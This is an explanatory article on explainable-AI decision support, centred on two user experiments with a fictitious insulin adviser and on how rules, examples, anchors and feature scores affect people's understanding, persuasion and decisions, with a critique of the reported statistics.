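# Testing AI explanations on people: what rules and examples do to understanding, persuasion and task performance

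## Decision support that explains its advice

A decision-support system is software that advises a person, who then makes the decision. Intensive-care staff may consult one before changing a ventilator setting, and online shops use a familiar kind, the recommender system, to suggest products a customer may want. Many of these systems explain their advice, in the hope that people who know the reasons for it will also know when to follow it. The research field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Finding out whether the explanations help people requires experiments with human participants, which are much rarer than new explanation methods.

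Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran two such experiments on insulin advice. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood glucose, and the right dose before a meal depends on exercise, alcohol, sleep and other circumstances. The researchers invented a system that uses these circumstances to advise a higher or lower dose than usual. Some participants saw a rule with the advice, some saw past cases and some saw no explanation. Rules helped people name the factor behind the advice, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved their decisions.

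### One piece of advice, four explanations

Suppose it is 8 °C before dinner and the system advises a lower dose than usual. An explanation of that advice could take any of these forms:

| Kind of explanation | What it contains | The insulin advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | An if-then statement of the condition that produced the advice | Below 10 °C the advice is a lower dose; above 30 °C it would be a normal dose. |
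| Example-based | One or more similar cases, with their outcomes | Yesterday, at 7 °C, a lower dose was right. Two months ago, at 31 °C, a normal dose was right. |
| Counterfactual | A change to the case that would have changed the advice | At 31 °C, with all else equal, the advice would be a normal dose. |
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each input contributed | Temperature 0.7, planned exercise 0.2, hours of sleep 0.1. |

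The rule and the past cases follow illustrations by van der Waa and colleagues; the counterfactual and the scores are invented to match.

Both the rule and the pair of cases compare the lower dose with a normal dose. That makes them contrastive explanations, which explain why the system gave this advice instead of a particular alternative. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the imagined alternative the foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) points out that one fact can have several foils, and that the causes that explain it against one foil will generally not explain it against another. So the reason for a lower dose rather than a normal one may differ from the reason for a lower dose rather than none. A contrast keeps an explanation short because it can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. But someone has to choose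 the foil, and if the system picks the wrong one, the explanation won't answer the user's question. The insulin experiments avoided this difficulty by allowing only two pieces of advice, higher or lower.

The decision boundary is the line between inputs that get different advice. In the first insulin experiment, the boundary for temperature was 26 °C, above which the system advised a higher dose. A contrastive rule can give the reader that number. The looser rule in the table leaves everything between 10 and 30 °C open, so it doesn't help a reader with a case at 20 °C. A pair of examples gives only a range for the boundary. Someone who sees different advice for one case at 20 °C and another at 29 °C can infer that the boundary lies between them, provided that temperature made the difference. If the cases also differed in planned exercise or sleep, the reader has to guess which difference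 mattered. More pairs would narrow the range but add more to read.

A counterfactual gives one point on the far side of the decision boundary, and it locates the boundary only if it makes the smallest change that would alter the advice. Feature scores contain no threshold, so a user who sees a score of 0.7 for temperature cannot work out whether a warmer evening would have changed the advice. Comparing the scores for two outputs does not solve this problem. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* that a feature can have the same rank for the fact (the actual output) and the foil (the alternative) while the system uses it in entirely different ways.

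### One decision or the whole system

All four explanations in the table concern one dinner. The literature calls such single-decision explanations local, and calls whole-system explanations, which describe how the system decides in general, global. In the insulin experiments, a whole-system explanation would have fitted on a card. The first experiment's system advised a lower dose for more than one unit of alcohol, more than 17 minutes of exercise, or diarrhoea and nausea. It advised a higher dose for less than six hours of sleep, a temperature above 26 °C or a tension level above 3. Water, caffeine and mood had no influence. Participants never got this card, so they saw its rules one case at a time and had to work out the rest themselves.

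*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that a scientist studying how galaxies form or an auditor looking for bias needs an explanation of the general pattern, while a rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Decision support involves both needs, because its users decide one case at a time but would like each explanation to help with later cases too.

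If a system is itself a short list of rules, its designers can read the explanation directly from those rules. Nobody can do that with a large neural network, so the usual remedy is to build an explanation afterwards that approximates the network's behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that a simple model which approximates a complex one across all cases will lead users to wrong conclusions, because users cannot tell where the approximation is accurate. Approximating the complex model only near one case is easier, which is a large part of why single-decision explanations are so common, but the approximation then holds only near that case.

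The insulin experiments did not address this problem. The system was fictitious and followed fixed rules, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so every rule that participants read was true of the system. Any shortcomings that the experiments found in rules therefore arose even though the rules were accurate. A method that approximates a real model would add its own errors.

### How software produces rules and examples

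The anchors of Ribeiro and colleagues are if-then rules for single decisions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes them as a widely used baseline. The method needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to feed it cases and record the output. For the insulin advice it would go roughly like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every meal.
2. Try adding each fact about the present meal in turn, such as "temperature below 10 °C" or "no alcohol planned".
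3. For each candidate rule, generate variants of the meal in which the rule still holds, and count how often the system gives the same advice as before.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest share of matches, and repeat until the share is high enough.

That share is the rule's precision. Write f for the system, x for the present case, A for the rule and z for a random variant in which A holds. The precision prec(A) is the probability that f(z) = f(x). Nobody can compute it exactly for a complex model, so the search works from samples and accepts a rule once P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here τ is the required precision, 0.95 in the paper's examples, and δ is the small probability of error allowed. To limit sampling, the algorithm draws most of its samples for the candidates still in contention. If several rules qualify, the best is the one with the largest coverage, the share of all variants to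 which it applies. The step-by-step search looks for a short rule rather than maximising coverage directly, because short rules tend to cover more.

Raising an anchor's precision tends to lower its coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an anchor of four words for a positive verdict on a text, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The rule is almost always right where it applies, but it applies to only about one text in eight. The trade-off gets worse near the decision boundary, where anchors can become quite complex or cover very little, according to *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023). This is unfortunate for decision support, because people presumably most want help with close calls.

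An anchor gives a condition that is sufficient for the model's output but doesn't show what happens when the condition fails, so it is also not contrastive. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a credit score of 649 or less is enough for a lending model to predict a bad loan. A loan officer can't use that rule to work out what the model would predict for a customer with a score of 660.

The 2018 method of van der Waa and colleagues produces the contrast directly. It gathers or generates cases near the present one, labels them with the system's own output and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then trains a decision tree, a flowchart of threshold questions, on these cases to separate the foil from everything else. The method finds the leaf of the tree that contains the present case and the nearest leaf that belongs to the foil, removes the questions that both paths share and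 presents the rest as the explanation. For the insulin advice, this might be a single threshold on temperature. The nearest leaf may describe only a handful of cases, so the researchers suggest accepting a somewhat longer explanation to use a more accurate leaf further away. By default the foil is the second most likely output, which they acknowledge may not be the contrast the user wants.

The same kind of tree can also supply examples. *Tribe or Not?* (2023) uses one to classify tweets, then picks the tweet closest to the one in question from those in the foil's leaf that the tree has classified correctly. Other methods select prototypes, a few typical cases that represent a whole class. When a method uses the nearest cases, its choice depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Two meals that match on temperature and sleep may differ greatly on alcohol, and whether they count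 as similar depends on how much weight the measure gives each factor.

Feature scores usually come from a linear model. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, fit this model to many slightly altered copies of the case and use its weights as the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had earlier created LIME, object that such scores don't indicate which other cases they apply to. For example, the word "not" counts as positive in a review containing "not bad", but a reader who assumes the same of other reviews will often be wrong.

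### From expert systems to the missing user tests

The first systems that explained themselves were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned with explicit rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) gives the medical system Mycin as an example. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) reports that the explanation was often a log of the rules that had led to the advice. Although such logs could be perfectly faithful to the program, non-experts found them hard to understand, and in many cases they only helped developers debug the system.

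Recommender systems brought a different style of explanation, the example, which tells users that a book was recommended because it resembles one they liked. They also brought a different motive, persuasion. Nunes and Jannach note that an explanation can help users make a better decision or persuade them to make a particular choice. Persuasion may be welcome to a shop, but it is a hazard in an insulin adviser that is sometimes wrong.

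Their review also indicates that researchers were more interested in proposing techniques and building tools than in evaluating them. Of the 1,209 papers they found in August 2016, they kept 217, and classed 101 of these as proposals of a technique, 89 as descriptions of a tool and 22 as evaluations. Papers on techniques and tools can also contain user tests, so 22 is not a count of all the tests.

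Complaints that AI explanations were not being tested on users became common. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a review by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), *Explainable Agents and Robots*, in which 97% of 62 articles stressed that explanations serve a user need, but 41% had not evaluated their explanations with users. A more recent count looks far worse. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) began with 18,254 papers that had keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study.

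The two figures cover different kinds of papers. Anjomshoae's 62 articles deal with robots and software agents, nearly all of which explain themselves to human users, so testing the explanations on users was an obvious step. The larger count includes any paper with the right keywords, even mathematical work that may never have been intended for users, and it would miss a study that described its participants in unexpected terms. The true share for decision support probably lies somewhere between the two.

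### What a user study has to do

To find out what an explanation does, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Even without an explanation, people given advice on insulin will use some common sense and learn something from the advice itself. A study therefore needs a control group that gets the same cases and the same advice with no explanation. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that any prior difference between the groups, such as in education or patience, is due to chance, which a statistical test can account for.

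In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one condition. Van der Waa's team used this design, with separate groups for rules, examples and no explanation. In a within-subjects design, each person goes through all the conditions, and their results are compared with each other. This takes fewer participants and removes much of the noise from differences between people, but what people learn in one condition carries over to the next. Someone who has read the 17-minute exercise rule a dozen times still knows it when the explanations disappear, so the "no explanation" condition no longer shows how people perform without an explanation. Varying the order of the conditions from person to person spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it.

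Researchers also have to choose what to record. They can use self-report, asking people whether they understood the system, whether they trust it and whether the explanation was clear. They can also use behavioural measures, such as whether people can predict the system's advice for a new meal, how often they follow it and how many of their final decisions are correct. Van der Waa and colleagues observe that most user studies in the field rely on self-report, and warn that people's answers may not match their behaviour.

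Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed a mock-up of a ventilator adviser to four physicians and four intensive-care nurses. The physicians found the screen with feature scores and rules useful, while the nurses found it too detailed. Such self-reports are helpful early in a design, but they are not evidence about whether either group would set a ventilator better, which the study did not set out to test.

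Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, according to how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task, or on part of it: doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researchers check the diagnoses. It is the most direct test and the most expensive.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Participants, often laypeople, might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or name a change that would alter the output.
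- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all. A formal quantity, such as the length of a rule, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Predicting the output is a typical proxy task, an artificial exercise in place of the real decision. (Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves keep that phrase for the level without people.)

Evaluating explanations with formal measures alone makes sense only when earlier work with people has shown that those measures matter. The 2018 foil-tree paper used this kind of evaluation. On three standard data sets, its explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, and the trees agreed closely with the models they explained, with a mean score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The paper used brevity as a stand-in for comprehensibility and left testing with users for later.

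The 2021 insulin experiments belong to the human-grounded level, as van der Waa and colleagues say. Their participants were healthy people who imagined having diabetes, so the answers did not affect anyone's blood glucose. The researchers preferred such volunteers because patients differ widely in what they know about their illness and sometimes hold false beliefs about it. This choice gave the researchers more control but made the experiments less realistic, and they say that an actual insulin adviser would have to be tested with patients.

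## Two experiments on insulin advice

Van der Waa and colleagues predicted how rules and examples would affect people's understanding, their readiness to follow advice and their decisions. They tested these predictions on healthy volunteers in two experiments, one on understanding and the other on following advice and making decisions. Because the volunteers were healthy, the results cannot show whether an insulin adviser is safe for patients.

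### What the researchers expected

The researchers defined system understanding as a person's ability to know what the system will do in a new situation, and why. Persuasive power is an explanation's capacity to make people follow the system's advice, correct or not. Task performance is the accuracy of the decisions that the person, the system and the explanation produce together. The researchers did not measure trust, which the field often studies, because they considered it hard to define and measure. They measured understanding and persuasion instead, since both influence how far people trust a system.

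The researchers expected rules to help people by improving their understanding of the system. A contrastive rule contains the decision boundary, so readers should learn which factor decided the advice and at what value, and then be able to predict the advice for other meals. If they also found out which of their own decisions were right, they could learn when to expect mistakes from the system. The researchers expected rules to persuade hardly anyone, because a threshold alone gives people no reason to believe the advice is good.

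Participants in the example group saw two past cases, one on each side of the decision boundary and both as similar as possible to the present case. The same advice had proved correct in one case, and the opposite advice in the other. The researchers expected examples to have the reverse effect of rules. They thought examples would raise people's confidence in the advice, because both cases showed successful advice, but would improve understanding only a little, because participants had to work out the boundary for themselves.

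Persuasion does no harm if the system is always right, but if it is right two times out of three, people who follow it blindly will be wrong one time out of three. The researchers therefore predicted that understanding would improve decisions and persuasion would worsen them, so they expected rules to lead to better decisions than examples.

### Why the patients and the adviser were imaginary

The researchers chose insulin advice because developers increasingly use AI in tools for managing diabetes, and because they needed a task that laypeople could understand and would care about. Participants first read a short story about a patient. The researchers hoped that people who imagined themselves as the patient would try hard to get the dose right, even if that meant overruling the system. Without that motivation, how often people followed the advice would be a poor measure of the explanations'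 effect.

To keep prior beliefs about diabetes from affecting the results, the researchers asked for people who did not have it, had no close relatives or friends with it and knew little about it from work or study. Even so, 16 of the 90 participants in the two experiments turned out to have a relative or friend with diabetes, and one more had experience of it through work. The researchers kept all 17 because they answered the initial questions about diabetes no better than the others did.

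With a fictitious system, the researchers could fully control which factor decided each piece of advice and how often the advice was wrong. They could also write the explanations themselves, because they wanted typical rules and examples rather than the output of one particular method. They revised the layout several times with XAI researchers and interaction designers so that neither kind of explanation would do better just because it looked better. The system advised only "higher" or "lower", so novices needed to know only what too much or too little insulin does.

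A real method would also have to find the right alternative to contrast with the advice and pick out the one factor that mattered. The researchers assumed it could do both.

### Experiment I: understanding the system

Forty-five people aged 18 to 64 took part in the first experiment, about 15 in each group. Their average age was 44, and their education ranged from lower vocational training to university. Each situation on the screen described three of the nine factors, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and mood.

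In the learning block, participants went through 18 situations. In each one, they saw the advice, along with an explanation unless they were in the control group, and then chose a higher or lower dose. The researchers did not tell them what the block was for or ask them to study the explanations, because people who know that explanations are being tested may read them more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

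The testing block consisted of 30 new situations without advice. For each one, participants predicted what the system would advise and picked the factor they thought had decided it. Afterwards they answered eight questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how well they understood the system.

Rules helped people pick the decisive factor. The rule group did better than both the example group and the group without explanations (p < .001 for both comparisons). A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and the researchers treated values below .05 as significant. Examples made no detectable difference compared with no explanation (p = .796).

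The control group, however, picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three factors. Participants could see which advice went with which situation, and they could guess from common sense that exercise probably matters more for insulin than mood does. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive. Participants would have had more to learn from explanations of a less familiar subject.

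Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice (p = .264). This is hard to reconcile with the finding that rules helped people identify the decisive factor. Each factor that counted changed the dose in only one direction (exercise, for example, never raised it), so someone who knew the decisive factor and remembered its direction would also have predicted the advice.

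Lucky guesses can explain only a little of the discrepancy. If people know the decisive factor in a share k of the situations and guess in the rest, they will pick the right factor in k + (1 − k)/3 of the situations and predict the right advice in k + (1 − k)/2. When k rises from 55% to 80%, the factor score rises by about 17 percentage points and the prediction score by 12.5. So if people knew the factors better, their prediction score should have risen three quarters as much as their factor score.

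Perhaps the rule group learned which factors were important without learning how to use them. Most participants who received explanations said afterwards that they found them difficult to apply to new situations. Or perhaps common sense was enough to get the direction right even when people picked the wrong factor, leaving little for a rule to add. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. The researchers also never asked participants to state a threshold, although they had expected people to learn the thresholds from rules.

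The published statistics for prediction also contain a mistake. The paper reports F(2, 42) = 14.816 with p = .264, where F compares the differences between group averages with the variation inside the groups. An F that large corresponds to a p value of about .00001, while a p value of .264 corresponds to an F of about 1.4. The result for picking the factor has the same F and the same effect size of .414, so someone probably copied them into the wrong place. The p value is more likely to be right than the F, since the researchers treat the difference as non-significant throughout the paper.

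### Feeling informed without feedback

Rules also raised felt understanding, people's own rating of how well they understood the system, compared with no explanation (p = .001). In their discussion, the researchers write that rules also raised felt understanding more than examples did, but this difference was not significant (p = .072).

People who felt they understood the system did not do better on the tests. The correlation between felt understanding and correct predictions was −.007, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between felt understanding and picking the decisive factor was .192, which was not significant either. Within the rule group, those who felt best informed tended to predict slightly worse (r = −.462), but the group was so small that this could easily be chance (p = .129).

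Part of the reason may be that participants in this experiment never found out whether the doses they chose and the advice they predicted were right, so they had little basis for judging their own understanding. They also had no information about the system's quality. Its advice was always correct, but participants' estimates of its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% and averaged 75%.

The researchers took this as a possible sign that people naturally tend to distrust the system. But in the second experiment, where the true accuracy was 67% and participants did get feedback, a different group also estimated 75% on average. People may simply guess about 75% for any computer that gives advice.

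### Experiment II: following and deciding

The second experiment used 45 new participants and an adviser that made mistakes. The rules from the first experiment now defined the correct dose, while the system used a version with three altered thresholds:

| Factor | Effect on the dose | Correct threshold | System's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
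| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Tension | Higher | Above level 3 | Above level 4 |

Suppose a patient plans 18 minutes of exercise, and the other two factors on the screen are water intake and mood, which have no influence. Because of the exercise, the correct dose is lower than usual. But the system ignores exercise of 20 minutes or less, and since it can only advise a higher or a lower dose, it presumably advises a higher one. A contrastive rule would then include the 20-minute threshold and describe the system accurately, even though the advice was wrong.

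To catch the mistake, a participant must know that 18 minutes is already enough exercise for a lower dose. The rule doesn't include this, so participants had to learn it from feedback. In the learning block, they found out after each decision whether it was right. The system's advice was wrong in six of the 18 situations. People who paid attention could discover that it was wrong only at around 18 to 20 minutes of exercise, at 27 to 31 °C and at tension level 4.

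In the testing block, participants saw 30 more situations, this time with the advice and any explanation, and chose a dose for each. The researchers counted how often participants followed the advice and how often they chose correctly. Afterwards, participants rated how well they could tell when the advice was right.

Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than the control group did. The difference was clear for examples (p < .001) and marginal for rules (p = .049). Examples appeared more persuasive than rules, as the theory predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = .068).

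The result for rules depended on leaving out one participant in the rule group, who followed the advice in only a third of the situations. The researchers acknowledge that this exclusion changed the outcome, but they report only the result without that person. Including such a low score would have lowered the group's average and increased its spread. Since p was .049 even without that person, the effect of rules would almost certainly not have been significant. The exclusion is also questionable because someone who rejects most of the advice may be careless or may distrust the system, and the experiment measured reliance on the system. The result for examples was much stronger and probably didn't depend on this person.

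The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .192), and neither did people's ratings of their ability to judge the advice (p = .069). The two measures had almost nothing to do with each other (r = .146). One participant with examples chose correctly 93.3% of the time, or in 28 of 30 situations, so it was possible to learn where the system failed. (The paper counts this as one error, but it would be two.)

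### Did people follow more wrong advice?

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow the advice more often "even when incorrect". That conclusion does not follow from the total amount of advice people accepted, which also rises when they accept more correct advice. The researchers reason that following more than 66.7% of the advice is excessive, since only 66.7% was correct. Anyone above that level must have accepted some wrong advice, but not necessarily more than people without explanations did.

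Because there were only two possible doses, the rate of following and the rate of correct decisions together reveal how much wrong advice a group followed. If the system was as accurate in the testing block as in the learning block, 20 of the 30 pieces of advice were right. Write r for the share of right advice that the group followed and w for the share of wrong advice. The overall share of advice followed, F (a different quantity from the test statistic), is

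F = (2/3)r + (1/3)w

People decide correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice. With only two doses, rejecting the wrong one always leaves the right one. The share of correct decisions, A, is therefore

A = (2/3)r + (1/3)(1 − w)

Subtracting A from F removes r:

F − A = (1/3)(2w − 1)

Solving for w gives

w = (1 + 3(F − A))/2

If a group follows the advice exactly as often as it decides correctly, w is one half, so the group accepted as much wrong advice as it would have by tossing a coin. Adding the two equations gives the share of right advice followed, r = (3(F + A) − 1)/4.

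With invented numbers, four groups might look like this:

| Invented group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed (F) | Correct decisions (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 70% | 63% |
| Explanation 1 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 73% |
| Explanation 2 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Explanation 3 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

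All three explanations raise the share of advice people follow from 70% to 80%, so a test that measured only this share could not distinguish them. But people follow as much wrong advice as before with explanation 1, more with explanation 2 and less with explanation 3. The formula gives the same results. For explanation 2, w = (1 + 3(0.80 − 0.60))/2 = 0.80, or 8 of the 10 wrong pieces of advice.

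The difference in w between two groups equals 1.5 × (the difference in F − the difference in A). So explanations made people follow more wrong advice only if they increased how often people followed advice by more than they increased accuracy.

The 2021 paper shows both sets of averages only in a bar chart. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the accuracies as 65% without explanations, 70% with rules and 73% with examples. The group without explanations did no better than someone who followed every piece of advice, who would score 66.7%. On these figures, if rules raised the rate at which people followed advice by more than 5 percentage points, or examples raised it by more than 8, people given those explanations followed more wrong advice than people given none.

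Explanations, at least those that gave examples, probably led people to follow a larger share of the wrong advice. The groups differed much more clearly in how often they followed the advice (F = 11.593) than in how often they decided correctly (F = 1.716). If individuals varied about as much on both measures, the group differences in following were roughly two and a half times as large as those in accuracy, which would mean that explanations did increase the share of wrong advice that people followed. But the paper does not report how much individuals varied in following, and the exclusion of one person from the rule group affects the comparison. The researchers could have settled the question by counting how many of the ten wrong pieces of advice each participant accepted.

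The accuracies should be read with some caution because they don't fit the published test result. Given the standard deviations that Schemmer and colleagues list, the accuracy test would have produced an F of nearly 5 and a p value near .01, but the published values are 1.716 and .192. So either the averages are closer together than listed or individuals varied more. In the meta-analysis, examples in the insulin task nevertheless show the largest benefit of any explanation over plain advice, with a standardised mean difference of 1.36. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and 0.2 is usually called small. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) also cites the 2021 study as a case of better performance with explanations, although that study's own test found no significant difference.

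### Two groups that never met

The theory was that rules improve understanding, and that understanding improves decisions. Experiment I tested people's understanding, and Experiment II gave different people a faulty adviser, so the researchers could not check whether the people who understood the system best were the ones who caught its mistakes, or whether good understanding protects people from persuasion.

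The researchers kept the experiments separate so that what people learned in one would not carry over to the other. Because of this separation, the lack of improvement in decisions could have several causes. Participants may not have understood the system well enough, may have understood it but let themselves be persuaded, or may have failed to learn the correct thresholds from the feedback. The researchers favour another explanation, which is that the rules and examples left out the underlying reasons for the advice.

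Small groups make all of these interpretations less certain. With about 15 people in a group, one unusual participant can shift the average noticeably, as happened with rules. Finding no significant difference in accuracy is also weak evidence that explanations make no difference. Van der Waa and colleagues say that little can be inferred from the small improvements they saw and that more evaluation is needed.

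Inferring a boundary from pairs of examples takes time, and 18 situations may have been too few. The researchers point out that a longer learning block could have changed the results for examples. Participants may also have kept learning during the 30 test situations, in which case their scores reflect both what they knew at the start of the test and what they learned during it. Comparing early and late test trials might have revealed this, but the researchers did not do so.

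The display also confused several people in the explanation groups, who did not know what it meant when a factor was highlighted. Only participants who saw examples complained that the information was not concise or well arranged. A better layout might fix this, or the problem may be unavoidable because examples require showing three cases, while a rule takes only a sentence or two.

### Recommendations for later experiments

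Van der Waa and colleagues wrote recommendations for XAI researchers who have little experience with user studies. The recommendations start with constructs, the abstract qualities that a study is meant to measure, such as understanding or persuasion. Researchers should define each construct, say how they expect it to affect the others and draw these effects as arrows in a diagram. They should also borrow ideas from philosophy, psychology and research on human-computer interaction before inventing their own. A study designed this way is informative even when its predictions fail. For example, the insulin experiments are evidence against the specific claim that a rule containing the decision boundary enables people to predict the system's advice, and other researchers can test that claim again.

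Van der Waa and colleagues advise choosing a use case whose task and participants fit the research question. A simplified task can be better than a realistic one if it gives researchers more control, but they should then limit their conclusions accordingly. Van der Waa and colleagues would also rather bring people into a quiet room than recruit them online, where participants are plentiful but the quality of their answers is uncertain. In their own study, however, the result for rules depended on a single person. A few hundred online participants would have prevented that, though their answers would have been noisier.

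They recommend combining self-reports with behavioural measures and measuring each construct in more than one way. In Experiment I, for example, both behavioural tests were meant to measure understanding, but people who did well on one did not reliably do well on the other. Among those without explanations, the correlation was only .134. Either the tests were too noisy for groups of this size, or knowing which factor matters and knowing what the system will do are separate skills. Rules improved performance on the factor question but not on the prediction question, so a study using only one of these tests would have reached a different conclusion about whether rules improve understanding depending on which test it used.

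They also advise researchers to check for biases, such as one explanation looking more attractive than another. In their own study they asked participants to rate readability, organisation, language, images and colour, but did not test whether the ratings differed between the groups. They found that the field lacked validated measures for user studies, meaning measures that other work has shown to capture what they are supposed to.

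## Measuring whether people understand a system

The insulin experiments tested understanding in two ways. Rules helped people name the factor behind the advice but did not help them predict the advice. Researchers commonly use four behavioural tests of understanding, and people can do well on any of them while missing something important.

| Test | What participants do | What people with a good score may still not know |
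|---|---|---|
| Naming the factor | Say which input decided the advice | At what value, or in which direction, that input changes the advice |
| Predicting a new case | Say what the system will advise for a case they haven't seen | Why it gives that advice |
| Predicting an altered case | See a case and its output, then say what the output would be after a change to the case | How the system treats cases unlike this one |
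| Spotting errors | Notice wrong advice and decide differently | Anything about the system, if they know the subject well |

### The right factor and the wrong prediction

Suppose an insulin adviser has only two rules:

1. If the patient plans more than 30 minutes of exercise, advise a lower dose.
2. Otherwise, advise a higher dose above 26 °C and a lower dose at 26 °C or below.

One participant has understood how the two rules fit together but thinks the temperature threshold is 20 °C. Another knows the correct threshold but thinks exercise makes no difference. Their answers for four meals would be:

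| Meal | System's advice and decisive factor | Participant with the wrong threshold | Participant who ignores exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exercise, 22 °C | Lower, temperature | Higher, temperature | Lower, temperature |
| No exercise, 25 °C | Lower, temperature | Higher, temperature | Lower, temperature |
| No exercise, 29 °C | Higher, temperature | Higher, temperature | Higher, temperature |
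| 45 minutes of exercise, 15 °C | Lower, exercise | Lower, exercise | Lower, temperature |

The participant with the wrong threshold names the decisive factor every time but predicts only two of the four pieces of advice, no better than chance. The participant who ignores exercise predicts all four correctly, but gets one of them right for the wrong reason.

A prediction test would catch that participant only if it included a meal that combines a lot of exercise with hot weather, and a random set of meals may contain few of those. Researchers can target the mistake directly by altering a case. The system advises a lower dose at 45 minutes of exercise and 29 °C, and a higher one if the patient cancels the exercise. Someone who thinks exercise is irrelevant has no reason to expect that change.

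Spotting errors also requires knowing the correct advice, as in the second insulin experiment. A person who has learned only the system's rules will predict its wrong advice without noticing the error, while a doctor who has never used the system might reject that advice at once.

### Reading off an answer or having learned it

Any of these tests becomes easier if the explanation stays on the screen. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people see an input together with an explanation and predict the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that many explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, comes with the model's predicted probability. A rule can also reveal the answer. Anyone who reads "below 10 °C, a lower dose" next to a meal at 8 °C can fill in the advice without having learned anything.

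Tests that keep the explanation visible measure how well people can apply it. This is still useful, because a real decision-support system would normally show its explanation while the person decides. To measure what people have learned, researchers have to remove the explanations and use new cases, as van der Waa and colleagues did in their test of understanding.

In an early controlled study, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) showed more than 200 participants examples of a system at work, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested their understanding. People who learned why the system had produced an output understood the system better than people who learned why it had not produced a different one. This result counts slightly against the idea that a good explanation is a contrast, since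 "why not" is the more explicitly contrastive question. According to a summary in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), explanations of what the system would do with other inputs had no appreciable advantage over the other kinds.

### People who may answer "I don't know"

When Ribeiro and colleagues tested their anchors on people, they measured participants' predictions by precision and coverage, the same two measures they used for rules. They told participants to predict a model's output only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". A participant's coverage is the share of cases for which they make a prediction, and their precision is the share of those predictions that are correct.

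The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Two of the models used personal records, one to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and the other to predict whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students first looked at ten outputs without explanations, then predicted the output for ten random cases. They then saw two explanations, one at a time, and predicted ten more cases after each. The explanations were either anchors or LIME's feature scores.

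The table shows the results before any explanation and after the first one. The last column is coverage times precision, which is roughly the share of all cases that people predicted correctly.

| Model | Explanation | Coverage | Precision | Correct, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| Income | Feature scores | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Income | Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% |
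| Re-arrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| Re-arrest | Feature scores | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| Re-arrest | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |

With anchors, people's predictions were almost never wrong. They were also fast, taking 13 seconds on average to make a prediction about income, compared with 28.5 seconds with feature scores. Anchors made people better at recognizing when they could not tell, but did not increase the number of cases they predicted correctly. Compared with having no explanation, that number stayed about the same for income and fell by more than half for re-arrest.

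Ribeiro and colleagues think it is more important for people to be right when they make a prediction than to predict more cases, because people who are confident and often mistaken can hardly claim to understand a model. This is reasonable, especially where mistakes are serious. Still, people who cannot give an answer in three cases out of four have not learned much about the system from the explanation. A second anchor raised coverage for re-arrest to 45.4%, at a precision of 95.8%, so people can predict more cases as they see more rules.

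The ranking of the two methods depends on how one counts "I don't know" answers. If people had tossed a coin instead of giving that answer, neither method would have been consistently ahead. In the income cases, they would have got about 72% right with one anchor and 66% with one set of feature scores, but 73% with two anchors and 81% with two sets of feature scores. For re-arrest, feature scores lead after one explanation (77% to 62%) and anchors lead after two (71% to 64%).

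The paper doesn't say whether the students could still see the explanations while they predicted. If they could, the near-perfect precision mostly shows that people can check whether a condition holds. The test cases were also a random sample, so students could do fairly well by guessing a person's actual income if the model was usually right.

### Forcing an answer

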